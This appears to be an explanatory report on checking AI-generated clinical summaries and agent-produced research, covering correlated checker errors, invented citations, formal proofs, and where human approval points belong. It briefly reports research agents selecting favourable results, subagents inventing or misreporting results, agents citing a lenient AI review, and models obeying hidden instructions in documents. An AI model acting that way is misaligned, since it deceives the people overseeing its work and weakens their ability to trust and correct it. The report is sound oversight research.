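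In a survey, 23 people compared ordinary AI drafts with AgenticSum's versions of three notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated hallucinations at 3.7 to 4.1 in the drafts and about 2 in AgenticSum's versions. The improvement is large, but the survey covered only three notes, all with drafts that contained hallucinations, and most of the raters had no medical degree. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system doesn't eliminate hallucinations or address subtle omissions.

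When the software rewrites the sentences it flags, the clinician has fewer errors to find. But if she receives only the finished text, she can't tell which sentences it flagged, and she should check those first. A hospital that uses such a system would do better to keep the flags visible after the rewriting.

### Errors that the drafter and the checker share

The main objection to all three designs is that a language model may miss the errors that another language model makes, and especially its own. What matters is how often the second check fails on the errors that the first has already missed:

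Share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

Suppose that each of two checks misses 10% of errors:

- If they fail independently, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.
- If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.
- If they fail on exactly the same cases, together they miss 0.10 × 1.00 = 10%.

Two checks that each catch 90% of errors could together miss 10, 50 or 100 out of 1,000, depending on how often they miss the same ones. A hospital that tested each check separately couldn't tell which of these numbers applied.

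VeriFact is particularly vulnerable to this problem. In the 2025 preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims, extracted facts from the patients' notes, and judged the claims against those facts. If the model misread an abbreviation while drafting a summary, it could misread it again while extracting the facts, and the false claim would then appear supported.

VeriFact disagreed with clinicians on about 11% of claims. Clinicians don't share the model's tendencies, so this comparison limits how large the problem can be. But false claims are a small minority, so VeriFact could miss a large share of them and still agree with clinicians on most claims.

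MedFactEval provides some evidence that models don't all make the same mistakes. If all ten jury members had, the jury could not have agreed with the physicians better than most of its members did individually. But the jury's lead over a single physician nearly disappeared on the summaries by DeepSeek-R1, which was also on the jury. Shared blind spots would have that effect. However, individual physicians also agreed with each other more on those summaries, and the intervals are so wide that the drop could easily be chance.

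*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the public dataset from the VeriFact study, includes judgments by several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on claims that clinicians also labeled. Anyone with access could count how often the models approve the same false claim.

One remedy is to check the draft with a system that works differently from the one that wrote it. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system in which a language model turns a claim into a database query without access to the patient's record. For Mrs. Dunn, the query would search for active warfarin prescriptions on the day of discharge and find none. The model could still write a bad query, but that is a different mistake from misreading a note, and a person can inspect the returned rows. The method can check only information that the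 hospital stores in database fields, which includes prescriptions and test results but not a doctor's reasons for changing a drug.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

Even a perfect comparison would show only that a summary matches the record. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. Chung and colleagues warn that copying and pasting can spread outdated text, and that an error can remain in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. Suppose a resident had copied Mrs. Dunn's admission medication list into a progress note on day five. The notes would then list warfarin both before and after the switch, and a checker that read only notes might reasonably conclude she was back on it. To find out, someone would have to check the prescription chart, or ask the ward pharmacist or Mrs. Dunn.

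The record can also lack things the doctor knows. The VeriFact study included summaries written by the patients' own doctors, who had seen ward notes and had conversations that aren't in the database. On single claims from these summaries, the software's agreement with the clinicians fell to about 65%, or 79% if "not supported" and "not addressed" count as one label. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds what she knows.

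Software that checks clinical text against the record would be least reliable on sentences the doctor contributed herself, because the record may not contain those facts. If it kept flagging true statements for this reason, she might start to ignore the flags. The same could happen with a patient who is new to the hospital and has hardly any notes. A sentence with no support in the record should prompt a question to whoever wrote it, since deleting it automatically could remove a fact that only the doctor knew.

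### Whether provenance links lead to checking

Provenance links are meant to make manual checking easier. MedAgentBrief's citations open the full source note, so the reader still has to find the right line. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes more precise links, which connect individual phrases in a summary to their source passages. In a usability study with patient records, these links helped readers answer questions about the source text more quickly. When the summary contained hallucinations, readers with links also answered markedly more questions correctly.

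This is good evidence that links help people who are already looking for something. A doctor about to sign a summary is not looking for anything specific, and the study doesn't show whether links would prompt her to check a sentence that looks right. Links might even discourage checking, if a page full of citations looks as though someone has already checked it. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, though they studied AI recommendations rather than citations in a text.

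A link can also lead to the source of the error. In Mrs. Dunn's draft, "warfarin" would have linked accurately to the admission note, where the claim came from. Dr. Marsh could have clicked on the link, found warfarin on the list and felt surer of the draft. To help him, the software would have had to show the latest entry about her blood thinner, or every entry that conflicted with the draft.

Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing sentence has no link for a reviewer to follow. But software that records which notes each sentence came from can also list the notes that no sentence cites. For Mrs. Dunn, that list would have included the note from day four.

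## Verification of research carried out by agents

Dr. Okoro could check Mrs. Dunn's summary because other people had filled in the prescription chart before the software drafted anything. An agent that carries out a study may choose the data, write the code, run the analysis and write the paper. The evidence then comes from the same agent as the text, and may contain the same mistakes.

A clinical summary should match what happened to the patient, which is a fairly clear standard. A research paper presents a new claim, so a checker has no existing answer to compare it with and has to judge whether the evidence is sound and supports the claim.

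### What a reader of the finished paper can see

| Layer | Question for the checker | What the finished paper shows | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | Does each source exist and support the claim? | The full list | The text of each source |
| Data | Are the data real, complete and suitable? | A description and some totals | The raw data and a record of what the agent removed |
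| Code | Does the program do what the paper describes? | At most a description of the method | The code itself |
| Statistics | Is the method suitable and the arithmetic right? | The tests and their results | The data and the code |
| Inference | Do the results justify the conclusion? | The whole argument | Knowledge of the field |
| Unreported choices | What else did the agent try? | Nothing | The trace, or a plan that the team registered beforehand |

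Suppose the agent in the earlier readmissions example, which dropped patients without a follow-up visit, reports that 45 of 300 patients on one drug (15%) were readmitted. A reader can confirm that 45 is 15% of 300, but only someone with the raw data could discover that there should have been 340 patients. Published code helps only if the checker runs it on the original data, because running it on the cleaned data would reproduce the wrong answer.

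Unreported choices can mislead even when every number in the paper is right. If two drugs work equally well and an agent makes 20 independent comparisons between them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A paper that reports only the comparison that came out significant looks the same as one whose researchers planned that comparison from the start. People also report selectively, but an agent can run hundreds of analyses overnight.

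*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes how Luo and colleagues evaluated two open-source systems that produce research papers and found four faults: choosing favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and selecting results after seeing them. Readers of the finished papers could easily overlook all four, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

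Most developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check an agent's research by rerunning it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, mostly for research on AI itself. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the traces or random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### Invented references

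References are the easiest part of research to check, since anyone can look them up, but reviewers at leading conferences still miss invented ones. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company found 100 probably invented references in 53 papers, each of which three to five experts had reviewed.

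Invented references also appear in other fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 affected papers among 17,842 from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, or 1.7%. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number of invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference paired a real paper's title with a list of prominent scholars, none of whom had written it.

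These counts are probably too low, at least in computing education, where the researchers counted only references they could prove false. They also don't show how many of the papers came from agents rather than from people who had asked a chatbot for references.

Agents that search the literature invent fewer references, but they often cite a real paper for something it doesn't support. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports this problem in roughly a quarter to a half of citations from current models with web search. A program that only looks up whether each source exists would miss these errors, so the checker has to open the source and look for a passage that supports the claim.

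The main new sanction is a one-year ban from arXiv, the site where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Announced in May 2026, it applies to authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026), such as a citation to a nonexistent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Journals can also retract papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions a publisher that withdrew an editorial over fake references, although the journal's own editors had written it.

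Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The rule is still reasonable, because an invented reference is good evidence that no author looked it up. But an author can use a reference checker to find and remove invented references before submitting, without verifying anything else in the paper.

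### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. It couldn't look up the answers because they hadn't been published. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

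The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders objected mainly to the choice of evidence and the inferences from it. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data. One tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that type could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who graded the other, found the methods bizarre and the writing so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

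Reproducing the results would not have revealed these problems. Rerunning the code might have given the same numbers, but the conclusion still would not have followed from them. An expert could see the fault in the finished paper, but a co-author who knew less about the subject might have been reassured by the working code.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, their self-review never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the self-review would also reject good research.

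Checks on intermediate results worked better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, which does part of the main agent's work, invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents and caught all five. The researchers also found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked experiments.

The sample is very small, at two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. However, a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. These results are good evidence that capable agents can produce reproducible but unconvincing research, though only weak evidence of how often this happens.

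### Human review as something to measure

Nguyen and Africa had spent months on the questions they were grading, but most agents' work will go to a supervisor or co-author who has less time and knows less about the problem. Ding and colleagues argue that this person's review is a stage of verification, and that its reliability has to be measured like that of any other check. A record of approvals isn't enough to measure it, because an approval given after careful review looks the same as one given without checking.

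Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 results are wrong, and that each of two reviewers approves 90 and rejects 10:

| | Wrong results rejected | Right results rejected | Wrong results approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 1 |
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9 |

To tell apart reviewers with identical approval logs, a research team would need to know how often each rejects wrong results and how often each accepts right ones.

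A reviewer's access to the work matters as much as her care in checking it. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only its output. The agent never completed a full task, because many different bugs can produce the same visible fault. It started to succeed once the feedback also drew on the code. A co-author who sees only the finished paper is in a similar position to the people who saw only the output.

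The survey has little direct evidence on people who supervise research agents. Most of its evidence on trust comes from other kinds of decisions, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems rarely measure trust. But the physicians in Biro's study missed errors, which is a good reason not to assume that review works.

### Planting a known error

One solution is to plant the error. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, sets out a procedure for testing an AI system that evaluates laboratory results:

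1. Establish the right answer independently of the system.
2. Keep a verified version of the case that contains no error.
3. Make a copy and change one fact.
4. Ask the system for a neutral evaluation of each version, then for an explicit audit, line by line.
5. Recompute the quantities from the inputs.
6. Locate the point where the system's reasoning departs from the reference, and quote it.
7. Record which system it was, how the tester accessed it, and when.

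The error-free version matters because a checker that flagged everything would catch every planted error. The comparison in the fourth step shows whether the system flags a problem unprompted or only when asked to look for one.

In July 2026, Lavinda tested whether the free version of ChatGPT could find five errors planted in a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid. With a neutral request, it found three. She then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and it found all five. The explicit audit that followed added nothing because all the planted errors had already been found.

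One of the errors it missed at first was a change from 2.75 milliliters of cyclohexene to 2.75 liters. With so much cyclohexene, the other ingredient, hydrogen peroxide, would run out first and limit the product to about 4.29 grams. With the correct amount, cyclohexene runs out first and the limit is about 3.97 grams. The experiment produced 2.20 grams:

- With the planted error: 2.20 / 4.29 ≈ 51% yield
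- With the correct amount: 2.20 / 3.97 ≈ 55% yield

ChatGPT reported a plausible-looking 51.2% and praised the product's purity. After the hint, it identified the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%. A model can therefore find an error without repairing it, so a reviewer who sees that it has "corrected" the unit still needs to redo the calculation.

The pilot is a demonstration, with one run per case and one person scoring the answers. Some of the altered cases differed from the originals in more than one detail. The pilot tested an AI evaluator, so it provides no evidence about human reviewers. A research team could use much the same procedure on people by planting one error in some of an agent's analyses and counting how many the co-authors find. The team would have to remove the planted errors before anyone relied on the work.

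### Formal proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Verification can be most complete in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. A person or program writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows by fixed rules. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof highest among eight levels of checks and a model's own judgment lowest.

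On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and many have accompanying Lean proofs.

If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the formal version, regardless of how persuasive the text is. The proof is just as valid if the model failed at every other problem, whereas testing thousands of hypotheses in a drug study and publishing only the successes would be alarming.

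A proof assistant's kernel can't determine whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Lean, for instance, has a type for natural numbers in which 2 minus 3 equals 0. A person who chose that type by mistake for a theorem about differences could get a valid proof of a different theorem. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an explainer from the software company noze, adds that someone should check for extra axioms and for gaps in the smaller results a proof relies on.

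Lean's kernel doesn't check citations, so a correct proof may also be less original than it appears. In August, OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Only about 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI has said that some of the others could contain errors. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated an argument the other two depended on, and it revised 14 more. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of 722, or about 2.4%. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher, since hardly anyone had had time to read them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*,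 relaying Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

The unformalized manuscripts need human readers, and some are hard to read. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article from The Conversation whose author says a colleague tried to read one on a problem he knew well and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another result, and its output labeled that result a serious hallucination. This doesn't prove the result wrong, because the model's output could also be mistaken.

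### VITAL and agents in clinical trials

No kernel can check whether a drug trial has chosen the right patients or counted every harm. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a procedure for deciding whether an agent is fit for a particular job in drug development. Most of them work at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. VITAL asks a company to complete four stages before it relies on an agent's output:

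1. Define the agent's purpose, its permitted data and its forbidden actions, and rate the risk.
2. Set up controls, such as minimal permissions, a list of approved sources and logs that allow someone to reconstruct each run.
3. Test the agent's behavior throughout the workflow, including its planning, searches, tool calls and handoffs to people.
4. Assemble the evidence in a file that an independent reviewer can inspect, with rules for when to repeat the tests.

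The risk rating is a product of four numbers:

Risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

An agent's score is its autonomy rating multiplied by three other numbers. Autonomy runs from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for an agent that changes its own behavior over time. The other three numbers start at 1 and rise if mistakes are hard to undo, the agent's work is hard to reconstruct, or patients could be affected. In one worked example, an agent that plans and runs an analysis of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, the minimum for a "high" rating. The company would then have to test the agent with repeated runs, missing data and malicious instructions, and an expert would have to approve the question, the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report.

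Burugupalli and colleagues rate risk before accounting for human review. They count review as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. This is a much more demanding standard than having someone read the final report.

The rating depends heavily on how a company classifies its software. A tool that only summarizes has an autonomy score of 2. If a company used it to draft the harms section of a clinical study report, with the same multipliers as in the example, the rating would be 2.5, or "low". That seems too lenient for a document that goes to regulators. VITAL sets a minimum rating for uses that affect patients' eligibility or direct care, but a company might decide that a report written after the trial affects neither.

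VITAL is largely untested. Its developers applied it to four use cases: the disease analysis, choosing trial sites, rescuing slow recruitment and comparing trial designs. None of these involves drafting a trial report, and the scores are illustrative. The use cases show how to use the procedure, but not whether it catches faults that a company's existing checks would miss. Burugupalli and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors get the same results.

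### Whether checking can be automated

Lotz and Wenzel argue that checking is now the bottleneck in research. Agents can produce an analysis in minutes, but a person still has to read the sources, and the traces of complex agents are usually too long for anyone to review. Mo estimates that the gap between scientific output and people's capacity to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This assumes that agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays the same. The estimate is probably too high, because the doubling refers to the length of task an agent can complete, not the amount of research it produces. The estimate also leaves out any help people get from software.

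That help can be substantial. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours. If those figures are right, the formal check took about a fifth as long as developing the solution. Lotz and Wenzel also see large gains wherever people can define a correct result in advance. A laboratory tests an analyzer against reference standards and then uses it without rechecking every sample. Researchers could do the same with a program that has one fixed task, such as measuring tissue in an image.

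An agent's choice of program and data is harder to test in this way because it changes with every question. Another model could check that choice, but it may make the same errors as the agent. Software is also poor at tracing a failure to its cause. Ding and colleagues report that even leading models are right only about 14% of the time when identifying the step at which a group of agents went wrong.

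The case for automation is therefore strong for looking up references, rerunning code, recalculating statistics and checking formal proofs, but much weaker for judging whether a study used suitable data or whether its conclusion follows. AI reviewers might learn to make these judgments, and the self-reviews in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are encouraging, but the reviewers would first have to show that they can tell a good paper from a bad one.

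Where software can't check everything, people can check a sample. Mo proposes automated checks for all results, human inspection of a random sample and of anything the software flags, and full review for high-stakes claims. If 2% of the values in a dataset are wrong, the chance that a random sample contains at least one of them is:

- 50 values checked: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%
- 150 values checked: 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

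A sample of 150 values with no errors is fairly good evidence that fewer than 2% are wrong, however large the dataset. The same method works for references. Sampling can't reveal analyses an agent ran and discarded unless the agent kept a record of them.

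## Approval points: where in the workflow a person must decide

A research team can often check an agent's results by sampling, because a wrong value in a dataset usually does no harm until someone uses it. A hospital may want the agent to wait for a person's approval before a prescription is issued, because an error there can harm a patient the same day.

An approval point is a place in a workflow where the system stops until a person allows it to continue. A message telling a doctor what the agent has just done is not an approval point, nor is a request that counts as approved if nobody answers within ten minutes, because the agent can then continue without anyone deciding. Approval also differs from sign-off, which means adopting a document as one's own. A doctor who lets an agent book an appointment has only approved that action.

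### One discharge, five steps

Suppose Mrs. Dunn's hospital gives its agent more to do. The agent reads her chart, drafts the discharge summary, reconciles her medicines, books her follow-up and sends a letter to her family doctor. To reconcile her medicines, it compares what she took before the stay with what she should take now, then updates her list. It again copies the name of her blood thinner from the admission notes, so it puts her back on warfarin instead of apixaban.

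| Step | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read the chart | Nothing to undo, unless the agent opens a record it had no right to see |
| Draft the summary | Yes, until someone relies on the draft |
| Reconcile the medicines | Partly: a doctor can correct the list, but can't take back a dose |
| Book the follow-up | Yes, if someone notices before the appointment |
| Send the letter | No: the hospital can send a correction, but the family doctor may already have acted |

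The hospital could make the agent ask Dr. Marsh before each step. He would see everything it proposed to do, in order. However, each of the five steps may involve several tool calls, and tasks in PhysicianBench took an average of 27 calls. If Dr. Marsh spent 20 seconds on each of 27 requests, he would need nine minutes. Stanford's physicians typically took 10.7 minutes to write a whole summary. He might still miss the error, because opening the admission notes is a reasonable request and the agent would never ask for permission to skip the prescription chart. His best chance of catching it would come when the agent asked to put warfarin on her list, but he might have stopped reading the requests by then.

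Approving the plan takes much less time, perhaps a minute. If the agent plans to take her current medicines from the admission notes, Dr. Marsh can change the source to the prescription chart. That correction would prevent the wrong list, follow-up and letter. But if the only step listed is "reviewing medicines", he has nothing to correct. He also can't see what happens after he approves the plan. For example, the tool for opening the chart might fail, and the agent might use the admission notes instead.

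A third option is to stop the agent only before consequential actions, in this case changing Mrs. Dunn's medicines and sending the letter. Dr. Marsh then makes two decisions and sees the exact change each time. If the request displays the new prescription beside the active one, he sees that the agent would start warfarin and stop apixaban, which should at least make him ask why. Errors still get through in steps that nobody classed as consequential. The agent could book a clotting test without approval, because anyone can cancel an appointment, but in the original case a request for a clotting test misled Mrs. Dunn's family doctor.

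If Dr. Marsh approves only the finished document, he makes one decision on a polished text, as in ordinary review. He has already missed the warfarin once that way. This approval also protects Mrs. Dunn only if the agent waits for it before taking any action. Otherwise, the prescription may already have gone to the pharmacy when he reviews the document.

For this discharge, the best arrangement is probably for Dr. Marsh to approve the sources in the plan and then the two actions that are hard to undo. That would require three decisions instead of 27, but Dr. Marsh would still have to read the summary before anyone signed it.

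Research teams can use the same approval points, but they should put more weight on the plan. If a team approves and registers the analysis plan in advance, readers can tell whether an agent made one comparison or twenty. Few individual steps need approval, apart from irreversible ones such as unblinding a trial or submitting the paper. The agent that dropped patients who had no follow-up visit is a harder case, because it may have decided to drop them only after finding the gaps in the data. The plan could have required the agent to stop and ask before excluding anyone.

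### Three studies of people checking an agent

An approval point is useful only if the person can tell a good request from a bad one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent operates a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

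In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Magentic-UI already had three of the four placements: users could edit the plan, had to approve irreversible actions and received a summary with the final answer. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in an error. In the hardest task, 10 of 12 participants miscalculated how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when there were only two.

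The traces were long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. Participants judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were correct. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with citations | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
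| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations fit the pattern. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process. Plan approval has the same problem, because a sensible plan can make people trust work they haven't checked.

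For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace.

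Those two extra judgments seem to have come from rejecting fewer correct answers rather than finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, and caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. They caught errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, although that difference could be chance.

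Their confidence changed more than their accuracy:

| Judgment | Average confidence, ordinary trace (1 to 7) | Average confidence, new interface (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one, but with the new interface they were about equally confident. A hospital that tells its doctors to get a second opinion whenever they feel unsure would therefore lose a useful warning sign by installing the new interface.

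The checklist may have caused this. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green check mark. Each average is based on only 11 wrong acceptances, and the confidence interval for the effect barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy. A doctor would know more about the subject than these participants did about aquarium prices, but she would rarely have five minutes for one request.

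### Approval by habit

None of the three studies measured how often people approve requests out of habit, though the first contains a hint that some do. Three of its 12 participants had concerns about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In Biro's experiment, sending a faulty reply unedited isn't proof of habit, because the physician may have read it carefully and missed the error.

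A high approval rate is poor evidence that reviewers are approving out of habit, since the agent may usually be right. A hospital would learn more by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and by measuring how long reviewers take, because nobody can read a page-long letter in two seconds.

The number of approval points probably matters as well. Suppose that one discharge in ten contains one wrong request, and that it always concerns the medicines or the letter:

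- 27 requests per discharge: one wrong request in 270
- 2 requests per discharge: one wrong request in 20

The agent performs equally well in both cases, but the doctor who gets 27 requests per discharge has far more practice at approving them. If reliable software makes people less vigilant, as Biro and colleagues suggest, removing the harmless requests could help her catch the harmful ones. Nobody has shown this for clinical agents, but it would be easy to test.

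The wording of the request may also encourage approval. Participants in the Microsoft study wanted to be able to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting an action. If rejecting a medicine list means Dr. Marsh has to reconcile it by hand, he has a reason to accept a list that looks nearly right. A button that let him replace warfarin with apixaban would reduce that pressure.

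### Limits that don't depend on anyone's attention

Hospitals can make some errors impossible by following the usual principle of least necessary access, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. This is safer than relying on a doctor to catch those errors. For example, if the agent can't cancel prescriptions, the doctor doesn't have to check whether it canceled any.

The record system should enforce these limits, because an instruction to the model is a much weaker safeguard. A developer can tell a model never to send a letter without approval, but the model may fail to follow the instruction late in a long task, or may follow a contrary instruction hidden in a document it reads. If the mail server blocks every letter without a recorded approval, neither failure can result in an unapproved letter being sent.

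Escalation rules define when the system must stop and hand a case to a person. For discharge summaries, a hospital might require this when two blood thinners conflict or when the agent fails to open the prescription chart. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should check for these conditions, since an agent that has overlooked one of the drugs won't report a conflict. The hospital also has to keep the rules narrow, because if half of all discharges trigger one, doctors will again have a long queue of cases to approve.

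Logs cannot stop an error in progress, but without them nobody can work out later what happened. A useful log records what the agent opened, what each tool returned, who approved each action and what that person could see at the time. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centers, warns that agents' failures happen faster and are harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation. It notes that some patient-messaging tools can already send replies themselves, depending on how the hospital configures them.

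### A physician over every use

How much an agent may do without approval is now also a political question. At the June 2026 meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA), delegates voted to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI in healthcare, covering diagnosis, prescriptions and care management. Under these laws, such tools would have to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The AMA's press release describes AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker, and calls physician oversight essential to any use of AI in patient care.

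There is a strong case for requiring a person to decide. Nobody can list in advance every way an agent might fail, and a treating physician may know things that aren't in the record. Multi-step agents also leave less time to react. Vaidya (2026) points out in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that an agent working without oversight could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can intervene.

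Older AMA policy is more specific about timing. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution proposed for the June meeting, reprints a rule that physicians should apply their judgment earlier in the care plan as the potential for harm rises. Another rule requires a physician's consent and final review for any record that AI generates on the physician's behalf. For Mrs. Dunn, a doctor would have to decide on the blood thinner early and read the finished summary. The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, which should exclude approval by someone who can't judge the work.

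The main weakness of the AMA's argument is that a physician may still miss errors, as the evidence on review has shown. Requiring her approval more often could make her less attentive. The AMA also represents physicians, who have a professional and financial interest in remaining necessary. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that physician approval makes each kind of task safer.

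An agent could also act "at the direction of the treating physician" without the physician approving every action. A physician can direct a nurse with a standing order that covers many patients, and the June wording doesn't rule out similar instructions for an agent. It therefore doesn't determine where the approval points should go.

### Authority that grows with evidence

On October 13, 2026, the AMA released a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary for the National Law Review, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework isn't binding. It consists of four topics with questions, which a hospital could apply to Mrs. Dunn's agent as follows:

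1. What clinical function does the AI perform? The hospital names the task, the patients and the setting. Drafting a summary and reconciling medicines are separate functions, even if one product does both.
2. What shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails? The hospital looks for evidence from similar patients, and more of it where a failure would do more harm. Good summaries for uncomplicated pneumonia are weak evidence about patients who switch blood thinners.
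3. What may it do, and under what conditions? The agent might draft without asking, but only propose changes to medicines.
4. Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes? The framework ties responsibility to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The hospital then keeps monitoring the agent and revises its answers to the second and third questions. If the agent reconciles medicines correctly in hundreds of varied cases, the hospital could let it update routine items without approval and leave decisions about blood thinners to a doctor. The hospital withdraws that permission if the agent's performance drops.

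The "AI Resident" proposal also argues for bounded delegation, comparing an agent to a doctor in training. Residents work under close supervision at first and gain independence task by task. Hospitals do not require a senior doctor to approve every act of a competent resident forever, since that would waste both doctors' time and leave less supervision for beginners. Supervising a proven agent as closely as an untested one would waste time and supervision in the same way.

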